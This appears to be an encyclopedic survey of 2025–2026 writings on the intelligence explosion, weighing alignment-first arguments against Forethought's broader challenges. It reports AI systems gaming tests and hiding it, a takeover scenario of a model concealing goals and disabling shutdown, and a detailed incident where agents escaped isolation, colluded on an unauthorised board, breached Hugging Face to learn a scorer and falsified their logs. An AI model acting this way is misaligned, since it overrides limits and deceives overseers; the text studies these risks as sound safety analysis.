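# Writings since 2025 on the challenges of an intelligence explosion beyond alignment

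## What an intelligence explosion is and what these writings dispute

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid and sustained rise in the collective capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, driven largely by AI systems doing AI research. Since early 2025, researchers have asked what such an event would require of governments, companies and the public, beyond the technical work of getting AI systems to do what people want. The central paper in this literature is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), from Forethought, a small research nonprofit that studies the transition to very capable AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research would lead to a rapid series of consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions, and that people cannot always leave those decisions to future AI systems.

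### How AI could speed up its own improvement

An AI company might have two thousand people working on improving its models. If they built a model that could do their job, the company could run a million copies of it. Those copies might find a cheaper way to train the next model, the company could then run even more copies of that one, and so on. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the result as years of AI progress in months or less. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, and according to the paper, automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more.

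Some of this automation has already happened. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic measured this itself, and the figure covers only its own work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people agree in advance on a trigger point for the start of the explosion, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's figure is not directly comparable to that threshold, but it is no longer negligible next to it.

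Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill set out in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*:

- In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms and training methods, which yield better AI researchers on the same hardware.
- In the chip technology loop, AI systems design better chips, and better chips run more capable AI.
- In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more chips, so that more AI systems can run.

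The software loop gets most of the attention because it needs no new factories, but a feedback loop does not necessarily lead to an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, presumably including Xerox's own engineers, so it sped up work on the next copier, but the effect died out almost immediately. The same might happen with AI. The first generation of AI researchers could double the performance of the next, that generation could manage only a further 50%, and progress would level off. Rapid growth lasts only if each doubling of research effort yields at least a doubling of performance, many times over.

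A toy model shows why the threshold is there. Let $R$ be the total research effort that AI systems have put in so far, and let software performance grow as $R^r$, so each doubling of effort doubles performance $r$ times. If better software means proportionally more research per day, then $dR/dt = kR^r$ for some constant $k$, and each doubling of $R$ takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. With $r = 1$, every doubling takes the same time. With $r = 1.5$, each takes about 71% as long as the last, so the doublings keep getting faster. With $r = 0.7$, each takes about 23% longer than the last, so they keep getting slower.

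MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate roughly even odds that a software loop would produce accelerating progress. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which appears on Forethought's *Our research* page, gives a reason for caution about such models. Ord points out that each trip round the loop takes time, and that growth can shoot toward infinity only if that time shrinks rapidly toward zero. At present, training an AI system from scratch takes months. His objection applies more to the most extreme curves than to fast growth in general, because he also finds a neglected class of growth rates that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the September 2026 paper also treats the explosion as uncertain, accepting that hardware limits, tasks that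 resist automation or diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent it.

Much of what worries MacAskill and Moorhouse would follow from advances in AI research. They expect the new supply of researchers to cause a technology explosion, a large and sustained increase in the general rate of technological progress. Their headline figure is a century's worth of progress in a decade. Robots that can build factories and more robots could then produce an industrial explosion, so the paper covers drone swarms and asteroid mining as well as chatbots.

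### Alignment, superintelligence and two kinds of takeover

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. For example, if a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a broken program pass its tests, a misaligned assistant might delete the tests instead of repairing the program.

Some people use "alignment" more broadly. Readers discussing *alignment is not all you need*, an essay from around the start of 2025 by someone at the AI safety training organisation BlueDot Impact, distinguish intent alignment, where the system tries to do what its creators want, from alignment with human values. The dispute arises mainly under the narrower meaning, intent alignment, because a system that reliably served everybody's interests would leave much less to argue about.

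The narrower meaning leaves open whose goals the system should serve, and what it should do when they conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI instructed both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the President's orders. How confident must the AI be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses? Developers can settle such questions in a model specification, a written statement of how their AI should behave. It is also sometimes unclear what counts as misalignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse count ChaosGPT, a 2023 stunt in which someone told an AI agent to destroy humanity, as deliberate misalignment, although in one sense the agent was doing what its user asked.

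Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Chess programs have been better than any human player for about two decades, and a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in many fields at once, including physics, law, military planning and persuasion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, which MacAskill and Moorhouse define as AI that performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

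In an AI takeover, AI systems with their own goals take control from humanity. For example, a model might work out that its developers would retrain it if they saw its real goals. It would then behave well until they deployed it, after which it would copy itself widely and break into the systems that could shut it down.

In a human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to gain control over a country or the world. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes leaders who replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and so no longer need human supporters. It also describes military robots that pass every security test and later stage a coup for whoever secretly programmed them to be loyal.

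The army that bought those robots would call them misaligned, but the people who gave them their secret loyalty got exactly what they intended. A method that reliably made AI systems follow somebody's intentions would therefore guard against AI takeover but not, by itself, against human takeover, and an aspiring dictator would find it useful.

### The all-or-nothing view

MacAskill and Moorhouse oppose a view they say is common among people who expect superintelligence. On this view, outcomes are "effectively all-or-nothing" and depend only on alignment. Either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses control, or it succeeds and people use aligned AI to solve all their other problems.

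MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the conclusion that nobody needs to prepare now for anything except alignment. The argument for that conclusion is that if misaligned AI takes over, a treaty on mining asteroids will be worthless, and if AI is aligned, a superintelligent adviser can draft a better treaty than today's lawyers could. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that it often makes sense to leave a problem until aligned superintelligence can help to solve it, which they call deferring or "punting". For example, someone who expects AI to transform drug discovery soon has little reason to pay for more manual searching today.

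It's hard to tell how many people hold the full view. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite two earlier pieces for it, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes, and add in a footnote that they don't mean to imply AI governance has dealt only with misalignment. Forethought's newsletter introduced the same view with the weaker word "sometimes". It may be more a way of reasoning that people slip into than a doctrine they openly hold.

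An exchange in the comments under *alignment is not all you need* shows how "alignment" can change meaning between arguments. One reader argued that a company without a working alignment solution dies, so any company that had one would be sure to use it. The reader also argued that once AI is aligned with human values, people have no need to keep economic power, because the AI would use the economy's resources for their benefit. The essay's author replied that a system could act in its creators' best interests and work fine for them, yet still not be great for the world. The reader then conceded having meant intent alignment in the first argument and value alignment in the second. One forum exchange can't establish how common this slip is, but it does show where some of the appeal of the view that solving alignment is enough comes from. The first argument is about a technical problem that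 engineers might solve, while the second assumes a much larger achievement.

### Necessary, most urgent, sufficient

Three separate claims about alignment often appear together. The first is that alignment is necessary, so without it the future goes badly whatever else people do. The second is that it is the most urgent task, so the next hour or dollar does the most good when spent on it. The third is that it is sufficient, so once people have it, the other problems will be solved as a result.

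$A$ stands for "people solve alignment in time" and $G$ for "the future goes well". The claim that alignment is necessary means that $P(G \mid \text{not } A)$ is close to zero, and the claim that it is sufficient means that $P(G \mid A)$ is close to one. These probabilities alone don't determine what is most urgent, because that also depends on how much a given amount of work would change each of them.

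Suppose a researcher thinks that misaligned superintelligence would permanently end human control, and that people have a 50% chance of solving alignment in time. She also fears that a president with an obedient robot army would cancel the next election, and because of risks like this she expects the future to go well in only 60% of the cases where alignment succeeds. Her overall chance of a good future is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If a grant could raise the chance of solving alignment by two percentage points, or the chance that things go well afterward by one, then spending it on alignment would add 1.2 points to the total and spending it on preventing coups would add 0.5. So she should work on alignment, even though she believes that complete success would still leave a 40% chance of things going badly. These numbers are invented, and others would put coups first, but she can hold the first two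 claims and reject the third without contradicting herself.

Real positions come close to hers. The essay *alignment is not all you need* says that alignment may require rapid, fundamental advances in machine learning, decision theory and philosophy, though it does not rank alignment first. It then describes problems that would remain after a perfect solution, such as races between developers and workers losing all their bargaining power. Another forum post, *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, supposes that "we're lucky" and AI reliably does what its operators want, then turns to the immense power this would give the operators. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI takeover is still much more neglected than it should be, and they give it little space only because others have covered it well. They and their colleagues don't object to specialists either. Forethought's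 newsletter calls people who concentrate on one challenge admirable, and criticizes only the "single-issue voter on AI", who treats the other challenges as if they did not count.

The first two claims also have critics. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to prefer a high chance of a modest payment to a low chance of a successful rebellion. If that worked, people could in many circumstances pay misaligned AIs to cooperate, and alignment would not be strictly necessary. On urgency, Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. Someone could accept both criticisms or neither and still deny that alignment is sufficient, and that denial is the one thing most of this literature shares. Forethought states on its home page that even with aligned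 AI, the world might face AI-enabled autocracies, races to grab resources in space, and hard questions about how to treat digital minds (AI systems that might have morally important experiences or interests).

### The main writings, January 2025 to September 2026

- **January 2025:** *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, on people losing influence step by step without any coup.
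- **Around January 2025:** *alignment is not all you need*, on coordination, power and the economy.
- **March 2025:** *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (preprint in June).
- **March 2025:** *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson.
- **March 2025:** *AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt.
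- **April 2025:** *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar.
- **April 2025:** *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal*, by Michael Nielsen.
- **April 2025:** *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, on states that no longer depend on their citizens' work.
- **August 2025:** *Better Futures*, a series by William MacAskill on improving futures in which humanity survives.
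- **January 2026:** *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on whether society is mature enough for the power that AI will bring.
- **September 2026:** *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and, in a personal capacity, scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft; Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported it on 28 September.

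Forethought's research page lists its newer pieces without dates. They include *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, by Tom Davidson; *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, by Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse; and *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Stefan Torges.

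## The case for putting alignment first

People who put alignment first think AI takeover differs from the other dangers of an intelligence explosion because it would leave people unable to deal with any of them. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, raised this objection in a comment on the forum post announcing MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. The paper lists AI takeover first among the challenges, and Colbourn replied that it "trumps all the others". Most of the others can arise only if humans still control superintelligent AI, which he thinks is very unlikely.

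### The argument

The full argument runs like this:

1. If people build a superintelligence with goals that nobody intended, it will probably take control.
2. Every other challenge presupposes that people still decide what happens.
3. Nobody knows how to align systems too capable for people to oversee.
4. So before anything else, people should either learn to align superintelligence or not build it.

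The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* that to disempower humanity, AI systems would have to be both in a position to do it and motivated to do it.

The worry about motives starts with how developers train AI systems. They reward behaviour that scores well rather than writing in goals directly, and find out afterwards what they have made. Nate Soares, in an interview with Persuasion, compared the result to a strange alien organism. He described users whose coding assistant kept changing the tests that a program had to pass. When they objected, it admitted the mistake, changed the tests again and hid that it had done so. Soares concluded that the assistant in some sense knew what its users wanted and did something else. A much more capable system with unintended goals would also have a reason to acquire resources and avoid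 shutdown, even without any hostility to people, because both help with almost any goal.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gives reasons to think such a system could win. He expects AI to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons, and he doubts that governments could simply switch it off. He thinks an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

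The second step needs less defence, because after a takeover no human treaty or law would bind the AI systems in charge, and nobody could try again.

The claim that no method exists is based on the limits of current alignment methods. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. After that, training rewards whatever looks good to them. Testing has a similar weakness, because AI systems can recognise a test and change their behaviour in response, so a clean result may be weak evidence of how they will behave later. Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will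 work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. Colbourn goes further and says nobody has shown that the problem can be solved even in principle.

### More research, or a halt

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. He found it hard to decide whether he would sooner trust the values that Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would reach on reflection or those of a median human. On that view, alignment research has made real progress but may not keep up with future models, and the natural response is to do more of it.

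Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares drew a different conclusion in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. Yudkowsky wants an international coalition to ban large training runs and seriously enforce the ban. He argues that engineers usually learn from failures, but that with superintelligence the first critical attempt has to succeed. Colbourn also wants a global moratorium as soon as possible. He would lift it if there is a consensus on how to align superintelligence, or if the world collectively decides to accept the remaining risk.

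Colbourn points out that a halt, unlike alignment research, would remove nearly all the other problems in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, because they too depend on somebody building superintelligence. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thinks that if people have no good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, and no reason to think they could align one, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build it. So a person can favour a halt without believing that takeover matters far more than everything else. The case for a halt is weakest on feasibility. Moorhouse suspected that he and Colbourn disagreed about how productive and practicable a pause would be, though he granted that the paper perhaps should have made more of the option.

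Christiano takes a position between these. He thinks developers should probably slow down now. He told Patel that they should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence partway through the explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

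Christiano gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals control what happens on Earth, and that the US president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

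Part of his evidence is that training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the available fixes are promising but partial.

The rest of his warning concerns the speed of AI progress. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of tasks that take freelance workers about ten hours. AI systems had completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier, and around 40% by November. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the whole previous decade, and that if the same happened in machine learning, AI could start to improve itself very quickly. He put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds,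 up from 50% two months before, but had low confidence in the data behind the new estimate.

The step from mathematics to machine learning is the least certain part. Christiano granted, in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), that machine learning is messier and that shortages of computing power hold it back more, though companies also put far more money into it. Outsiders have trouble checking this because the companies hold the important data. Christiano said three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent weeks reviewing private data at Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his. They could not publish the results.

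His best-known estimate is that takeover would be "something like a coin flip". People who repeat it sometimes drop the condition. It applies if developers build AI as quickly as they can and in the easiest way they can, and he hopes the real probability is much lower because they won't do that. Even with realistic policy responses, he still calls the risk exceptionally high. He has no quantitative model behind any of his figures and describes such numbers as subjective opinion. Infobae and Patel report several others from the same autumn:

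| When | Estimate | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control | One year | None reported |
| September 2026 | 15% chance of the same | Three years | None reported |
| November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% chance of takeover | One year | None stated |
| November 2026 | Significantly more than 10% | One year | Developers go full speed, without precautions that would slow them |
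| November 2026 | About 50% | None given | Fastest and easiest route |

Christiano's one-year figure rose from 4% to roughly 10% in two months, if he means about the same thing by "catastrophic loss of control" and "takeover". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, so his alarm is harder to dismiss as habit. But Mowshowitz remarked, in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, that Christiano might have outlined much the same world in 2016, except for the timing. The evidence of 2026 seems to have changed his expected timing far more than his view of how events might unfold.

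### The Hugging Face incident

Christiano's argument relies heavily on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents (running copies of a model that act on a computer by themselves) and intended many of them to work in isolation and without internet access. Some got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

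Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

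Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they had inferred from a published description of the test that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed contained small falsifications. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so none of this raised their scores.

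OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four kinds of misalignment behind the incident: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced it.

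Together, the findings are good evidence of misalignment in the ordinary sense. The instructions told the agents to use only the intended route, but agents joined the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One agent stopped on the grounds that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left.

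Before these reports came out, Fortune (2026) had stressed that the models showed no malicious intent and were completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is true but only limited reassurance, because the argument for putting alignment first requires not malice but a system that pursues some goal and doesn't stop at what people have forbidden. These agents did that for days.

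Christiano compares the incident's course to that of a takeover attempt, but names two large differences. The agents did not come to see humans as obstacles to overcome, and they did not aim for full control. This case does not show how likely agents are to do either. In the version of the report that Redwood Research published, the investigators list questions they did not cover, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. They could not run the main model themselves. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require outside researchers to run all the models involved and to search the training data for similar incidents.

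The incident is also only weak evidence that alignment is unachievable. OpenAI had left off safeguards it uses in its products. In a later test, OpenAI found that restoring the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These are the company's own measurements, and they concern systems whose reasoning people can still read and understand. They support better safeguards for present models, but they provide little evidence about systems beyond human oversight.

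### How reliable alignment would have to be

Colbourn thinks superintelligence would need at least "13 9s" of safety, or 99.99999999999% reliability. He compares this with published techniques that cut harmful outputs by 80%, deception by 90% or successful attempts to bypass a model's restrictions by 99%. He sets the bar this high because an AI will act a vast number of times. If it acts a trillion times and each action has a one in ten trillion chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1.

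Another commenter in the same discussion thought one or two nines might be enough. Most actions are far too small to lead to a takeover, so the AI might get hundreds or thousands of real chances instead of trillions. Catching it once would also teach its developers a great deal and let them change the system. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, people catch it with probability $c$, and otherwise it fails unnoticed. If people always fix the problem once they catch it, the chance that the AI succeeds first is

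$$\frac{s}{s+c}.$$

With $s$ = 1% and $c$ = 50%, that is about 2%, however many attempts the AI would otherwise have made.

This is a much better picture than Colbourn's, but it assumes that catching an attempt leads to a fix. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these findings were, and the tests resumed. Halving $c$ to allow for ignored warnings raises the AI's chance in the example to about 4%. The formula also treats $s$ and $c$ as fixed, but a capable AI might wait until its chances improved.

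Moorhouse offered a related reason for hope, which is that engineers build dependable bridges and aeroplanes from parts that sometimes fail. They can do this because they know the failure rates, add backups and stop failures from spreading. He had no informed view on whether AI developers would ever know their systems that well, and called this a reason "to be pretty freaked out". The July agents passed their discoveries to one another, so one agent's failure quickly became hundreds. Backups made of similar models might share the same fault.

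### What "default" means

MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves wrote that there are reasonable arguments for expecting takeover as the "default" outcome. Colbourn asked how anyone could accept this and still put the risk at only about 10%, and what would happen in the other 90% of cases. Their paper cites a survey of AI researchers in which just over half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from loss of control over AI.

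Moorhouse replied that a default outcome is what happens if nobody takes specific countermeasures, which doesn't make it likely overall. The paper had attached the same qualification, "without concerted efforts to prevent it". He allowed that "default" still implies some real risk, perhaps 5% or more. For example, it would be misleading to call death the default outcome of a road trip just because everyone would die if the driver never steered out of oncoming traffic.

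Let $T$ be takeover and $C$ be serious countermeasures. Then

$$P(T) = P(T \mid C)\,P(C) + P(T \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C).$$

If the chance of takeover is 80% without countermeasures and 10% with them, and there is a 75% chance that people take them, the overall chance of takeover is 27.5%. In this invented example, takeover is the default outcome but probably doesn't happen. Christiano's coin flip is a conditional estimate of the same kind.

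Colbourn can accept the definition and keep his conclusion. He puts the chance of takeover at about 90% if people build superintelligence, because he thinks no countermeasure would work except not building it. For him, $P(T \mid C)$ is therefore nearly as high as $P(T \mid \text{not } C)$. They disagree about whether anything people do after deciding to build superintelligence would help much, rather than about the word "default".

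They also disagreed about who has the burden of proof. Moorhouse said a person can reject a prediction that dolphins will run the world in 2050 without describing what the world will look like instead. He added that critics of 1970s forecasts of collapse from overpopulation could not have named the inventions that would prevent it. Colbourn answered that anyone can say why dolphins won't rule, since they can't build technology, and that he had seen no comparably sound argument that people can control superintelligence. He has a point about the dolphins, but his 90% needs something closer to a proof that alignment is impossible, which the lack of a proof that it's possible doesn't provide.

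Moorhouse argued that even a danger that would ruin everything else need not take all the effort. A car crash on the way to a wedding would undo all the preparations, but no couple spends nearly the whole budget on car safety. Colbourn objected that crashes are rare, and imagined instead that one of the couple is joining a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list expect to be a death trap. In that case, Colbourn argued, the couple should spend the money on stopping the launch. Moorhouse agreed that anyone who thinks AI takeover is overwhelmingly likely should focus strongly on preventing it, and he called the present work on prevention "embarrassingly inadequate". He also calculated how the relative importance of other work changes with a person's estimate of the risk. He thought people would more likely than not avoid a full takeover, so they would still face the other challenges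 in a large share of possible futures.

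## Forethought's case for preparing for many challenges at once

Even if people avoid an AI takeover, they would still have to deal with the other challenges of very fast technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for preparing by estimating how much faster technology would advance once AI could do most research, and by listing the decisions people would then face in quick succession. Their case needs both the estimate and the list, because people have always had many problems, and a burst of progress in one field would mostly concern its specialists.

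### What counts as a grand challenge

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of these developments grand challenges, and they define the term exactly in a footnote. A grand challenge is a development where decisions about how to handle it alter the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. The percentage refers to a scale. At the bottom is immediate, painless human extinction, and at the top is a civilisation where everyone is perfectly moral and works together to produce the best outcome. If $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the values of those endpoints, and $a$ and $b$ are two ways of handling the development, the condition is

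$$\frac{|E[V \mid a]-E[V \mid b]|}{V_1-V_0} \geq 0.001.$$

The expected values are based on the probabilities an idealised observer would assign at the time, so a danger avoided by luck could still have been important.

The idea is broader than existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. It differs in three ways:

- Partial losses count. A technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources can be a grand challenge.
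- Probabilities matter more than possibilities. If a stable world dictatorship could fall to a revolution, but almost certainly wouldn't, humanity would keep its potential and still lose most of the expected value of its future.
- Nobody has to care about the distant future. For someone who values only the next few decades, a grand challenge is anything that significantly changes the value of those decades.

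The example of the regime that seizes 1% shows roughly where the threshold lies. Suppose the regime wastes everything it takes, value is proportional to resources, and the rest of the future goes as well as it could. The seizure then reduces the future's value by 1% of the scale, so a law that cuts its probability by ten percentage points is worth 0.1%, which just meets the threshold. If the future would otherwise reach only half of the top value, the same law is worth 0.05% and falls below the threshold.

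Nobody can confidently do this calculation for real cases, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't give percentages for their categories in the main text. The minimum is also low. By the same arithmetic, removing a 10% risk of a takeover as bad as extinction could be worth 10% of the scale, a hundred times the minimum. Readers can therefore infer from the list that a problem deserves somebody's attention, but not how it ranks against the others.

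The paper has ten categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned AI systems take control |
| Highly destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, drone swarms, far larger nuclear arsenals |
| Power-concentrating mechanisms | Armies and bureaucracies of loyal AI systems |
| Value lock-in mechanisms | Treaties that nobody can ever break, technology that fixes people's preferences |
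| AI agents and digital minds | Liability for what agents do, welfare and rights for AI systems |
| Space governance | Claims on asteroids and other star systems |
| New competitive pressures | Races to cut corners on safety, easier blackmail |
| Epistemic disruption | Mass persuasion, but also better forecasting and fact-checking |
| Abundance | Great wealth that people could share widely or waste |
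| Unknown unknowns | Technologies and ideas that nobody has thought of yet |

Some of these challenges are opportunities. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a century of technological progress might more than double average incomes, and that richer societies tend to spend more on safety. The challenge is to get those benefits early enough and spread them widely.

The dangers also interact. Engineered bioweapons are both a direct threat and a tool for blackmail, which works best for groups reckless enough to use them. Cheap manufacturing could have similar effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. Their footnote wrongly gives the volume of a 4 × 4 × 2 cm drone as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. Ten billion drones would therefore need slightly more space than the hangar they cite,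 but this barely affects their point.

### The growth of AI research effort

The estimate behind "a century in a decade" starts with the growth of effective training compute, which is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to get the same result with older algorithms. Developers have increased the raw computing power in notable training runs by about 4.5x a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same performance by about two-thirds each year. Together, these increase effective training compute by about 13x a year, though MacAskill and Moorhouse use 10x.

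Better training can increase the number of AI researchers indirectly, because developers can use the same progress to make a model of fixed ability cheaper to run. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (pieces of text) for GPT-3.5 in late 2022. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04, 500 times less. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as roughly a 10x improvement a year. Inference compute, the computing power available for running models, also grows by about 2.5x a year. Each year, companies could therefore run 25 times (10 × 2.5) as many equally capable AI researchers as the year before. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and the paper uses 4%.

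The 25x estimate could be too high or too low, and its least certain part is the factor of 10 for running costs. MacAskill and Moorhouse say in another footnote that making a language model twice as cheap to run takes about four times the effective training compute. If so, a tenfold gain in effective training compute makes models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run, and AI research effort grows by about 8x a year. Actual prices fell faster than that, though cheaper chips or thinner profit margins may explain part of the fall. The 25x estimate also leaves out some gains. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the main training run add another 3x a year, and developers can use progress to make models smarter as well as cheaper.

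MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort, at 25x a year, would grow 600 times faster than human research effort. They compare annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Measured by doubling times, which are about two and a half months for AI and 18 years for humans, the ratio is closer to 80, which is still enormous. The choice of measure affects one of their strongest claims, that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow far faster than before. A hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, which supports them. But if each doubling took 100 times as long, AI research effort would grow by about 3% a year, slower than human research effort does now.

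Their scenarios do not assume that present trends simply continue:

| Scenario | Training compute × algorithms × inference compute | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coming decade, no software loop | 2.5 × 2 × 2.5 | 12.5x | About $10^{11}$ |
| Coming decade, with software loop | 2.5 × 8 × 2.5 | 50x | About $10^{17}$ |
| Decade after parity, conservative | 1 × 2.5 × 2 | 5x | About $10^{7}$ |
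| Decade after parity, aggressive | 2 × 5 × 2.5 | 25x | About $10^{14}$ |

In the slower scenario for the coming decade, developers scale up training runs another 10,000-fold, an average of 2.5x a year, before they reach limits on electricity and other inputs. Algorithmic progress keeps its past relationship to training compute, so algorithms improve about 1,000-fold, or 2x a year. Inference compute continues to grow at its current rate of 2.5x a year.

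The software-loop scenario changes only the middle factor, algorithmic progress. AI systems that improve AI software add a further millionfold gain, which raises that progress from 2x to 8x a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a gain this large is possible because, on some measures, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. They expect the best possible software to be far more efficient than the brain.

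None of this matters much until parity, when AI systems collectively contribute as much research as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider parity likely within two decades and think it could come much sooner. Their conservative scenario then assumes that training runs stop growing and no software loop appears.

### From research effort to technology

More research does not yield proportionally more technology. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and people working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from growth economics that includes both effects:

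$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A}=\alpha S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

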